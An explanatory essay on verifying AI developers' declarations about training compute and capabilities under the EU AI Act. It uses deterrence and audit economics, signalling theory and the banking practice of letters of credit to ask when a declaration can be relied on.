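# Verifying Developers' Claims About Training Compute and Model Capabilities

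## What developers declare, to whom, and why it is hard to check

Verifying AI developers' claims means finding out whether what a company states about its own model is true. Most such claims concern either how much computation went into training the model or what the finished model can do. In an invented example, a developer tells the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, that its new language model took 8.4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Under EU law, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations must evaluate it for large-scale dangers, reduce those it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer below that threshold has far fewer duties. The Commission has only the company's word for the figure, because nobody from the Commission watched the training, the chips have since been used for other jobs, and the finished model contains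 no record of how many operations produced it.

The company's statement is a declaration, meaning a statement of fact that a developer makes about its own model or training run to someone who will act on it. The developer is the declarant ("provider" in EU law). Whoever acts on the declaration is the relying party, which is the Commission here but could also be a cloud company, an insurer, an auditor or a customer. Sometimes an independent examiner reviews the declaration, and the confidence this review adds is called assurance.

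The people who would be harmed by a wrong declaration mostly take no part in the exchange. The EU rules exist because of what the law calls systemic risks, which the European Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the examples. Someone whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack never had a chance to see or question the developer's compute figure. Since the people who would suffer most from an error do not decide how strictly declarations are checked, there is a fair argument for setting the level of checking by law rather than by bargaining between the developer and its customers.

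### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A language model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts those numbers to improve its output. Each multiplication or addition involved is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a cluster of chips sustaining 10^18 FLOP/s would need 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the main training run of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It also cites an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million.

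Legislators cared about a model's capabilities, such as whether it can write working software or find security holes in other people's. But the full range of those capabilities may become clear only after release, as the drafters acknowledged in *Recital 111* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, and by then some of the harm may have happened. So they used training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" and let a high total create a presumption of high capability.

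Evidence supports this choice. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting the next piece of text fall smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models that shows the trend. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips, and an outsider can in principle check the figure without seeing the model. The chips are bulky, and few companies make them. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

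Training compute approximates capability only loosely, and the approximation has been getting looser. Erben and colleagues find that compute only weakly predicts average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. In one of their examples, the score of a small model with 1.3 billion parameters on a standard mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, to improve reasoning. The researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that nobody had given a clear scientific justification for compute thresholds, and Erben and colleagues agree that the reasoning needs to be more transparent. She also complained that small models often beat large ones. They reply that the Commission may designate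 a model as risky whatever its compute, which defends the law more than it defends compute as a measure of capability. A relying party can have an accurate compute figure and still not know what the model can do, so a declaration about capability needs its own evidence.

### What the law requires developers to declare

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (*Article 51*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, recently amended the Act but left this threshold unchanged, as the Commission's consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026, shows. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 FLOP, because the training compute of notable models grew four- to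 fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024 and a fixed threshold covers more of them every year, including old ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

A developer whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets it or the developer learns that it will. *Article 52* also requires the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. Developers learn this early because training takes planning and an upfront allocation of compute, according to *Recital 112* as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that the authorities expect developers to estimate the total before a large run begins. The first declaration is therefore often a forecast, made before there is any record of the run to check it against. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer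 send the number and type of chips, the share of their peak speed it expects to achieve, the method and assumptions behind the estimate, and the shortest and longest durations it has planned for, followed by a fuller submission once training ends.

All this applies only to models above the threshold. The developer in the invented case has nothing to notify, so it would ordinarily declare nothing. The Commission could still obtain its figure of 8.4 × 10^24 under *Article 53*, which requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the computational resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission may set measurement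 methods to make such figures comparable and verifiable.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, do not have to provide this documentation unless the model presents systemic risk. This exemption is odd because whether a model presents systemic risk depends first on its compute total, which the documentation would have recorded.

| Declaration | Legal basis | Who receives it | What follows |
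|---|---|---|---|
| A model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP | Article 52 | European Commission | The heavier duties apply and the model goes on a public list |
| A model over the line poses no systemic risk, because of its specific characteristics | Article 52 | European Commission | The Commission accepts the argument, or rejects it and the duties stand |
| Technical documentation, with compute, training time and energy | Article 53, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Officials judge whether the developer complies |
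| What the model can and cannot do | Article 53, Annex XII | Companies that build the model into their own products | They choose uses for it and meet their own legal duties |
| Summary of the content used for training | Article 53 | The public | Outsiders learn in outline what went into the model |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 91*, its request must mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A lawyer may send the reply, but the developer remains fully responsible for it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the replies are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model,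 bring in independent experts, and request access to the model and its source code.

The AI Office has begun enforcement by sending its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's trade report *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The European Commission still calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss problems, "a first tool of choice".

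SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the European presumption but outside the Californian law.

### Why the recipient does not simply look

As early as 2020, OpenAI and outside co-authors published a report on how hard it is for outsiders to verify AI developers' claims. One of its ten recommendations was that at least one laboratory should estimate the computing power used in a single project in great detail and report what it learned. Outsiders' access has not improved much since. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, developers generally give evaluators only "black box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect the training data, algorithms or weights.

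Developers' claims are hard to check partly for commercial reasons. To recompute a training total, an outsider would need to know the size of the model, the quantity of data, the number of chips and how well they ran, and competitors would like to have the same facts. EU officials must keep what they receive confidential, so trade secrecy alone does not keep the documents from the Commission. It does keep them from customers and the public, who have to rely on much less detailed information.

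Inspections also create security risks. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model, and each additional person or machine with access to it is another way for it to leak. Governments face a similar problem because even the location or size of a computing site can reveal strategic information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. An honest developer may have good reasons to refuse an inspection, so a refusal is poor evidence of dishonesty.

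The Commission's strongest power is to demand access to the model. This would show how the model behaves, which bears on capability but is only indirect evidence of how many operations went into training. Article 92 mentions the model, programming interfaces and source code, but not data centres. According to Erben and colleagues, a regulator can compare the developer's estimates with one another and with other disclosures, and large discrepancies would suggest a problem. But they note that a developer that falsified everything consistently would pass, because direct verification requires the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

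Money and skilled people are also scarce. Christoph reports that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that even fewer independent people are qualified to evaluate them. He cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 staff on this work by 2030. By comparison, the more aggressive projections that Erben and colleagues cite had hundreds of models over 10^25 FLOP by 2026. More staff would not solve every problem. The UN board judges that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that built them, because the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are not yet adequate.

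Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU official who wanted to see the machines would usually need another government's help. Developers can also rent capacity in whichever jurisdiction suits them. Cloud companies hold billing and usage records that could corroborate a developer's compute figure, but it is unclear whether the EU has the legal authority to obtain those records.

### Is it genuine, is it accurate, is it complete?

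In most cases, the relying party is left with a file of documents. It needs to find out separately whether the documents are genuine, whether their statements are accurate, and whether they include everything that should have been declared. Documents are genuine if they come from the person or body named on them and nobody has altered them since. Good evidence on one of these questions can be worthless on another. For example, a valid signature shows who is answerable for a figure, but not whether the figure is accurate.

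Erben and colleagues draw a similar distinction between developers who under-report a model's compute and developers who fail to declare a model at all. But a declaration can also leave out part of the work that counts towards a single model's total, as in the invented case from the opening. In its file, the developer reports 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run. The signature is real, the cloud invoices match the logs, and an examiner who recomputes the run gets the same figure. But the file omits two other pieces of work. Before the main run, the developer used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to have an older model write synthetic text for the new one to learn from. Afterwards it used 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model receives rewards for good answers. Under Recital 111, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning count towards the total along with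 pre-training, which is the main run. The total is therefore 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model above the 10^25 threshold.

Checking the file more carefully would not have revealed this omission. An examiner can test whether a document is genuine by inspecting it, and whether a figure is accurate by comparing it with the run it describes. An omission leaves nothing to inspect, so the examiner has to search for work that may not exist, on any cluster the developer owns or could have rented, in any country. A single invoice for undeclared work would disprove the claim that the file is complete, but finding many invoices that match the file would not prove it.

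Honest people can also disagree about what belongs in the total. Under a test that Erben and colleagues propose, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. Generating text with an older model would seem to do neither, and excluding that computation lowers the total to 9.3 × 10^24, back under the threshold. They would also excuse developers from tracking in detail any operations that together come to less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them; the two omitted items come to 19%. So the developer in the example may be concealing something, or may have read the rules in the way that suited it. A relying party that wants to tell the difference has to say beforehand which activities count, then ask the developer to list every run and every cluster and to state that there were no others.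 If the developer then leaves something out, it has given a false answer to a direct question, which is far easier to hold against it than silence.

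## Deciding whether a declaration can be relied on

A false answer to a direct question is easy to hold against a developer, but this deters the developer from lying only if exposure would harm it. A relying party should therefore estimate what the developer could gain or lose from a false statement before asking for any documents.

### What a false statement would cost the developer

A developer gains G from a false declaration and loses L if somebody detects the falsehood, which happens with probability p. A developer that cares only about money will tell the truth when p × L is greater than G, assuming it keeps the gain even after detection. If it has to give the gain back, p × L only has to exceed (1 − p) × G, which is slightly easier to meet.

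The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion therefore faces a fine of at most €600 million. If it puts the chance of detection at 10%, its expected fine is at most €60 million, so the threat deters only false statements worth less than that. At a 1% chance, the figure drops to €6 million. Because the law caps the fine, a regulator that wants more deterrence has to raise the chance of detection.

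Even €60 million may be too little. Suppose the duties triggered by crossing the European threshold would delay the developer's new model by a month, and the model will bring in 5% of the developer's turnover. The delay then costs about €83 million in revenue. If all of that were profit, the chance of detection would have to be about 14% before an honest declaration became more profitable than a false one.

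The actual fine will probably fall below the ceiling. The Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the developer has made. It must also give the developer its preliminary findings and a hearing, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A penalty that arrives years after a product launch deters less than an immediate one. But a developer that the Commission catches may also lose customers. The gain and the loss can also fall on different people, as when an executive earns a bonus for launching on time and the shareholders pay the fine.

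Article 101 covers misleading information, but it is unclear how widely. One clause applies to developers that fail to comply with a request under Article 91, the Commission's formal power to demand information, or that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second part could apply to anything a developer tells the Commission, or only to its replies to formal requests. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's page mentions only requested information, which supports the narrower reading. Even on that reading, a false notification might infringe Article 52, and the Commission can also fine infringements of the Act's other relevant provisions. The safest option for the Commission is to ask its question in a formal request, because the clause covers replies to those on either reading. The Commission can impose any of these fines only if it finds that the developer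 acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful developer that makes an honest mistake should not be fined.

L also depends on who receives the declaration. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, the Act sets a lower ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading replies to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk systems. If that ceiling applied to the invented developer, its maximum fine would be €200 million instead of €600 million. A cloud company, an insurer or a customer cannot impose fines, so for them L consists mostly of what the contract lets them do about a false statement, such as ending the service or claiming damages. They should settle those terms before relying on the declaration.

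*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a different duty, removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. It treats compliance as a game in which the developer weighs the model's performance against the expected fine, and the auditor weighs expected fines against the cost of inspections. Neither sees the other's choice in advance, as with an unannounced audit. Such an auditor has little reason to inspect developers it expects to comply, which in turn weakens their reason to comply. The paper also assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant technical facts about the AI model, for instance from registries under the AI Act, whereas anyone verifying a declaration has to establish those facts first.

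### What a passed check adds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a relying party receives 1,000 declarations, of which 100 are false. Its check rejects 60% of the false declarations and 5% of the true ones. The check therefore rejects 60 false declarations and 45 true ones, and passes 40 false ones and 855 true ones. About 4.5% of the 895 declarations that pass are false.

In general, if f is the share of declarations that are false at the outset, d the share of false ones that the check catches, and r the share of true ones that it wrongly rejects, then the chance that a declaration is false after passing is

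f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − r)].

With the figures above, this is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.855).

| What the declaration has passed | False ones left | True ones left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One check | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Two independent checks | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| Two checks that read the same source file | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| One check that cannot detect this kind of falsehood | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

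A second check brings the share down to 1.9% only if it is independent of the first. A false declaration that passes the first check must be no more likely than other false declarations to pass the second, and the two checks' errors on true declarations must also be unrelated. Two examiners from unconnected firms do not meet this condition if both recompute the total from the same training log. If the developer doctored the log, both will get the same wrong total, and the second report adds nothing, although the relying party may well feel safer with two signatures. A better second check would start from a record that somebody else made for another purpose, such as the cloud company's bills.

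Most real pairs of checks fall between these extremes. If the second check caught only 20% of the false declarations that got past the first, the share would be about 3.8%. Checks can also share an assumption. For example, two examiners might use different records but both leave out synthetic data because they read the counting rule the same way.

The last row of the table describes an omission like the one in the opening example. Recomputing the main run cannot reveal such an omission. The check removes some true declarations and no false ones, so false declarations make up a slightly larger share of those that remain. A relying party should therefore ask what kinds of falsehood a check could detect before asking how often it succeeds.

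The share of declarations that are false before checking matters as much as the check itself. If 30% were false, about 15% of those that passed the same check would be false; if 2% were, under 1% would be. Relying parties have little past experience from which to estimate this share for AI declarations, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. The best available guide is the developer's incentives, so the estimate should be higher for a declaration that saves the developer €80 million than for one that saves it nothing. The share of false declarations that the check catches is also a guess unless somebody has tested it on declarations already known to be false, and a dishonest developer that knows how the check works will choose a falsehood that passes it.

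A declaration that fails a check may still be true. Of the 105 declarations that fail the first check, 45 are true. After two independent checks, the relying party has rejected about 172 in total, and slightly more than half of those are true. Punishing a developer on that basis alone would be unfair, so a failure should lead to questions and further evidence before any penalty.

### What an unverified statement can convey

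Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her ability when the employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people prefer the easy one, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

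Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the interests of speaker and listener partly agree. The speaker then reports only a range within which the truth lies, and the report can be more informative when their interests are closer. (The economists Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such an outcome always exists, but corrected them and confirmed the result.)

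Suppose a model's danger is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the developer always wants the Commission to act as though the score were 10 points lower than it is. If the Commission took reported scores at face value, a developer with a score of 60 would report 50. If the Commission then added 10 points to every report, the developer would report 40. The developer would have a reason to misreport under any convention for exact scores, so the Commission could not rely on them.

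A coarse declaration can be relied on. The developer reports only whether its score is below or above 70, and the Commission treats "below 70" as 35 and "above 70" as 85, the averages of the two ranges. A developer with a score of exactly 70 wants the Commission to act as though it were 60. Since 60 is midway between 35 and 85, this developer has no preference between the two messages. Developers with lower scores prefer to say "below" and those with higher scores prefer to say "above", so both tell the truth. If the developer wanted the Commission to act on a score 25 or more points too low, the Commission would learn nothing even from this coarse declaration.

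The result assumes that the speaker knows the truth, that both sides know how far their interests differ, and that the speaker faces no penalty for lying. The two sides' interests conflict severely over a compute threshold. A developer just above 10^25 FLOP gains from seeming to be below it, much as Sally gains from claiming high ability, so a bare statement that a model is under the threshold is very weak evidence. A developer that declares itself over the threshold is usually speaking against its own interest, so the Commission can believe it with little checking.

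A company that gives a regulator a low figure for its training compute may also want customers and investors to think its model is powerful. Its statements to them about the scale of training are useful evidence against the low figure, because that audience gives it a reason to exaggerate the scale.

Declarations under the AI Act are not quite cheap talk, because a false one can lead to a fine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies speakers who can lie but are penalised for it, for example because a random audit may expose them. In its model, nearly every speaker exaggerates, and the listener discounts claims accordingly. A speaker who told the truth would be worse off, because the listener would discount that too. Speakers exaggerate less when the penalty for lying is larger. If it is small, many of them cluster at the most favourable claims.

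In Kartik's model, every speaker wants the listener to believe something somewhat more favourable than the truth. A compute threshold creates a different incentive, because a developer already below it gains little by claiming a lower figure. If developers understate their compute slightly, the declared figures should bunch just under 10^25 FLOP. A relying party that receives many declarations can look for this bunching, although some honest developers will also have planned their runs to stay just below the threshold.

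### When silence counts against the developer

Since listeners discount bare claims, an honest developer with a low figure has a reason to prove it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that when sellers can prove their claims at no cost, their best course is to reveal everything, because buyers assume the worst that fits what they say. Suppose a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. He knows how many are inside, and he may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

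*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot misreport them.

The Commission should interpret a vague claim about compute against the developer that makes it. If a developer could prove its exact total but states only that it used "less than 10^25 FLOP", the Commission should assume that it used almost 10^25, because a developer that had used half as much would have shown this. At that level, even a small omitted item would put the model over the threshold.

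Grossman's reasoning depends on proof being easy and doing little harm to whoever provides it. His examples are counting oranges and weighing a diamond, whereas proving how much compute was used in training can mean handing over logs that would be valuable to competitors. A developer may therefore stay silent to protect its secrets. A relying party can test this by offering to keep the records confidential or to have an independent examiner read them instead. If the developer still refuses, its silence becomes more suspicious.

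A developer's silence is informative only if the relying party knows that the developer has the information. Developers plan their compute in advance and pay for it, so they should know roughly how much they used. They may not know well what their models can do, and silence about a dangerous capability could mean only that nobody tested for it. The relying party should therefore ask which tests the developer ran and what the results were.

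Grossman rules out lying partly because sellers can guarantee their claims, and he notes that buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A customer can therefore ask the developer to put the compute figure in the contract, with a remedy if it proves false. If the developer will state the figure in a meeting but not in the contract, the customer should give it little weight.

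Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can detect concealment, and this is the assumption that fits AI developers worst. He points out that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." For training runs, no set of records can prove that claim of completeness. Treating silence as suspicious therefore works well for a particular record that the relying party knows should exist, but badly for work it has never heard of.

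Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A developer with 200 test results and a regulator with time for only ten would be in the same position, so the regulator should choose the ten itself.

### Checking only some declarations

Checking everything would be expensive, and Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when it is worth the money. In his model, one party knows how much it has earned, and the other can find out only by paying for an audit. They agree beforehand on who will pay what and when to audit. The best agreement resembles an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a fixed amount and the lender audits only if the borrower reports that it has earned too little to pay in full.

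A declaration needs checking when it would excuse the person making it from something. For AI, this means concentrating on declarations that a model falls below a threshold or poses no systemic risk despite its size, since these can free the developer from expensive duties. A declaration that a model exceeds the threshold subjects the developer to those duties, so it needs much less examination. But developers below the threshold ordinarily declare nothing, so a system that only checked declarations would miss the companies with the most to hide. The Commission would have to treat silence from a company with a large computing budget as a claim to be below the threshold, and check some of those companies too.

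Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth, but checks on AI developers' declarations do not. The hypothetical check above misses 40% of false declarations. Townsend also found that random audits can cost less than his rule of auditing every low report and still keep people honest, because the threat of an audit is enough. He considered this a serious limitation of the simpler rule, and gave bank and tax inspections as real examples of random auditing.

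On the earlier figures, a fine of €600 million would deter the invented developer from a false statement worth up to €60 million if the chance of detection were at least 10%. If an audit has a 60% chance of catching a false declaration, the Commission would need to audit one declaration in six. If the gain were €120 million, it would need to audit one in three. In Townsend's model, audits could in some cases become almost vanishingly rare, because there is no limit on how badly off a party can be after an audit exposes it. Article 101 rules this out by capping the fine.

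Random auditing also depends on the regulator's commitment to carry it out. Once the threat of an audit has made developers honest, most audits will find nothing, and a regulator short of staff will be tempted to skip them, which developers would notice. Publishing the audit rate in advance and reporting each year how many audits took place would make them harder to skip, without revealing which developers are next.

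### How much evidence the decision needs

No check removes all doubt, so the relying party has to decide how much doubt it can accept, given the harm a mistake would do. Let q be the chance that a declaration is still false after the checks, A the harm from accepting a false declaration, and R the harm from rejecting a true one. Accepting is better when q × A is less than (1 − q) × R, which is the same as q being below R / (A + R).

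Suppose that turning away an honest developer costs €1 million. If accepting a false declaration would cost €20 million, the relying party can accept a declaration with up to a 4.8% chance of being false, and the single check from the earlier example is barely sufficient. If accepting a false declaration would cost €50 million, the limit falls to just under 2%, which requires two independent checks. At €200 million the limit is about 0.5%, and even three independent checks leave a chance of about 0.8%. A fourth would be enough, but four independent sources on one training run may not exist. A single check could suffice instead if it caught about 96% of false declarations while still rejecting only 5% of true ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a comparable scale for audits, from a few weeks' work with limited access to continuous verification meant to catch active deception.

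These calculations give a sensible answer only if A includes everyone's losses. Suppose a cloud company would lose €20 million by serving a developer that had under-declared its compute, and people outside the deal would lose another €180 million. A company that counts only its own loss will stop after one check, although a limit of 0.5% is appropriate for the full €200 million. This is a reason to set the level of checking by law. Making the cloud company liable for the outsiders' losses would have a similar effect, if it could afford to pay for them.

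An official may also err the other way, by demanding more evidence than the risk justifies. He will do this if he faces public blame for accepting a false declaration but none for delaying an honest developer, since the developer bears the harm of the delay. Small developers will find the extra evidence hardest to afford. Whoever sets the standard should also weigh the harm of rejecting true declarations.

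How much evidence a relying party needs before it decides also depends on whether it can reverse the decision. A cloud company can rent out a month of computing capacity on modest evidence, compare the developer's account with its own usage records, and end the rental if the two don't match. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, so a relying party whose approval permits publication needs its evidence before it approves.

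## How banks pay on documents without seeing the goods

Banks that finance international trade also have to make commitments before they can check the facts. An exporter wants its money before it gives up control of its goods, and an importer does not want to pay a stranger for goods that may be worthless. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the exporter once it receives specified documents about the goods, and nobody at the bank inspects the goods. A regulator reviewing a developer's file is in a similar position, so the banks' method may work at least partly for AI.

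### One shipment, step by step

In October 1980 Austracan, an importer in New York, agreed to buy 1,350 cartons of canned tuna from Judric Seafoods of Hong Kong. Some of the tuna went missing, and the judgment in *AUSTRACAN (USA) v. Neptune Orient Lines* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 1985) records what happened at each stage. The case predates the current banking rules, but letters of credit still work in much the same way.

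Under the sale contract, Austracan set up a letter of credit in Judric's favour. A buyer does this by asking its bank, the issuing bank, to send the seller a written promise of payment. The promise states the amount, the expiry date and the documents the seller must produce. Neither the bank nor the buyer can withdraw it without the seller's agreement. A second bank, often in the seller's country, may confirm the credit by adding its own promise, so that the seller need not depend on a foreign bank.

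Judric's canning company packed the tuna into a container at its premises, sealed it and delivered it to the Manila pier of Neptune Orient Lines, a shipping company. Neptune's agent then issued a bill of lading. This is a receipt for the goods that also contains the terms of carriage and gives its holder the right to collect the goods at the destination.

Once the container was on board, the seller presented its documents, and the bank paid before anyone at Austracan had a chance to see the bill of lading. Under the current rules, a seller has 21 days after shipment to present its documents, and the bank then has five banking days to examine them.

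After paying, a bank passes the documents to the buyer, who reimburses it and exchanges the bill of lading for the goods. The shipping line MSC (2017), for example, requires the surrender of one original bill before it releases the goods. A bank can therefore keep control of the goods by holding the bill until the buyer reimburses it. *Tender of Fraudulent Documents* (1965) describes the shipping documents as the banks' security for the money they have advanced, and notes that buyers can often arrange to reimburse the bank only after the goods arrive.

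The tuna travelled by sea to California and by rail to New Jersey, where a lorry driver found the container without a seal on 2 December. The bank had already paid by the time warehouse workers unloaded the container two days later in front of a customs inspector. They counted 1,092 cartons, 258 fewer than the bill of lading showed. At Austracan's resale price of $46 a carton, the missing tuna was worth $11,868.

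### What each issuer saw

| Document | Who issues it | What the issuer saw | What it does not vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | The seller | Everything, but the seller is the one asking for money | Nothing in it is independent |
| Bill of lading | The shipping company or its agent | The outside of the packages or container | Hidden contents, quality and value |
| Inspection certificate | An inspection firm, preferably one the buyer has named | Usually samples, at one place and time | Packages it did not open, and anything that happened later |
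| Certificate of origin | Usually a chamber of commerce or a government office | Mostly the exporter's own paperwork | Quality, quantity and shipment |

The bill of lading looks like the strongest of these documents because the shipping company has no stake in the sale, but its staff rarely see inside a container that the seller has packed and sealed. The shipping line MSC acknowledges receiving a number of containers or packages "in apparent good order and condition", declares that it has no knowledge of the goods' value, and refuses liability for damage caused by how someone else packed a container. NYK, another shipping line, acknowledges receiving the goods "or package(s) said to contain the Goods".

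The bill of lading for the tuna shipment was marked "said to contain" 1,350 cartons and "shipper's load count and seal". The figure was the seller's own count, copied onto the shipping company's document. If the invoice also gave 1,350, a bank comparing the two would have seen the seller's count twice. The match would be no extra evidence that the count was right, just as agreement between two examiners who read the same training log is no extra evidence that the log is right. The bill is still good evidence that a particular container went onto a particular ship on a particular date.

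Wording like this may not protect the shipping company. The judge in the tuna case noted that American courts had long treated a weight on a bill of lading as initial evidence of what the company received. Phrases such as "said to contain" did not protect the company, however they were written. If it could not check a figure, it was supposed to leave it out. But the judge conceded that a bill with no figures might be of little use in commerce. He also knew of no court that had decided what to do about a sealed container at a pier without scales.

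The judge did not have to decide that question either, because Neptune's agent had also typed "pier-to-house", a trade term meaning that the shipping company itself had packed the container at the pier. This was untrue, but Austracan had no way of knowing that, so the judge held Neptune to the statement and to the count of 1,350. A company that signs a document may be held to statements about things its staff did not see, so it has good reason to word the document carefully.

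A buyer who wants to know what is in the shipment needs an inspection certificate and has to specify it precisely. Under the banking rules, if the letter of credit does not state who must issue the certificate or what it must say, the bank must accept any certificate that appears to serve its purpose. Asking for an "independent" or "competent" inspector hardly helps, because the rules let anyone except the seller meet that description. Read literally, this would include the seller's sister company. Even a good inspector who opens 50 of 1,350 cartons has direct knowledge only of those 50.

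### What the bank checks

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a private business organisation, writes the rules that most letters of credit adopt. The current version is the *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600. The rules bind the parties by contract when the letter of credit states that they apply.

Article 4 separates the letter of credit from the sale, so the bank still has to pay even if the buyer complains that the seller has broken their contract. Under Article 5, banks "deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance".

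Under Article 14, the bank must decide from the documents alone whether they appear "on their face" to meet the terms of the letter of credit. Details in different documents need not be identical, but they must not conflict. The description of the goods on the invoice must correspond to the one in the letter of credit, while other documents may describe the goods in general terms. The bank ignores any document that the letter of credit doesn't require. It also ignores any condition if the letter of credit doesn't specify a document to show that it has been met. For example, if a buyer writes that the tuna must be of high quality but doesn't require a certificate of quality, the bank ignores that condition.

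Buyers can ask for too much detail in a letter of credit as well as too little. The ICC's *ISBP 821 Revision Draft 2* (2025), proposed guidance on examining documents, warns that excessive detail often causes unintended consequences and late payment.

Article 16 allows the bank to refuse documents that do not comply. The bank may also ask the buyer to waive the discrepancies. To refuse, it must send a single notice, within the five days, that lists every discrepancy it relies on, or it loses the right to object. When the ICC began revising its rules in 2003, surveys indicated that banks were rejecting about 70% of presentations at the first attempt, according to the introduction to the ICC's *UCP 600* (2007). Fraud cannot plausibly explain so many refusals, and the ICC considered some of the banks' objections unsound. An official who examined AI developers' files in this way should expect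 many honest files to fail at first.

Under Article 34 of UCP 600, the bank is not responsible for whether the documents are accurate or genuine, or even for whether the goods exist. A bank that has followed these rules may therefore be unable to vouch that a file is genuine, accurate or complete. It knows only that the documents it asked for have arrived, look right and do not contradict one another.

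### When a bank may refuse because of fraud

These rules would help dishonest sellers if courts made no exception for fraud. In January 1941, Chester Sztejn and a partner agreed to buy bristles from Transea Traders of Lucknow, India. According to Sztejn, Transea filled fifty crates with cow hair and rubbish, obtained a bill of lading that described them as bristles, and claimed payment under the letter of credit. Sztejn asked a court to stop the bank from paying. The Chartered Bank, which was collecting the money for Transea, replied that only the documents mattered and that they were in order.

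In *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), the New York Supreme Court allowed Sztejn's case to go ahead. Nobody had proved the fraud yet, but at that stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. He accepted that banks should stay out of disputes about the quality of goods. But he treated deliberately shipping rubbish as different from delivering poor bristles, and he refused to let the rule protect a seller who had done so when the bank had learned of the fraud before paying. He also noted that a bank has its own interest in whether the goods exist, since they are part of its security.

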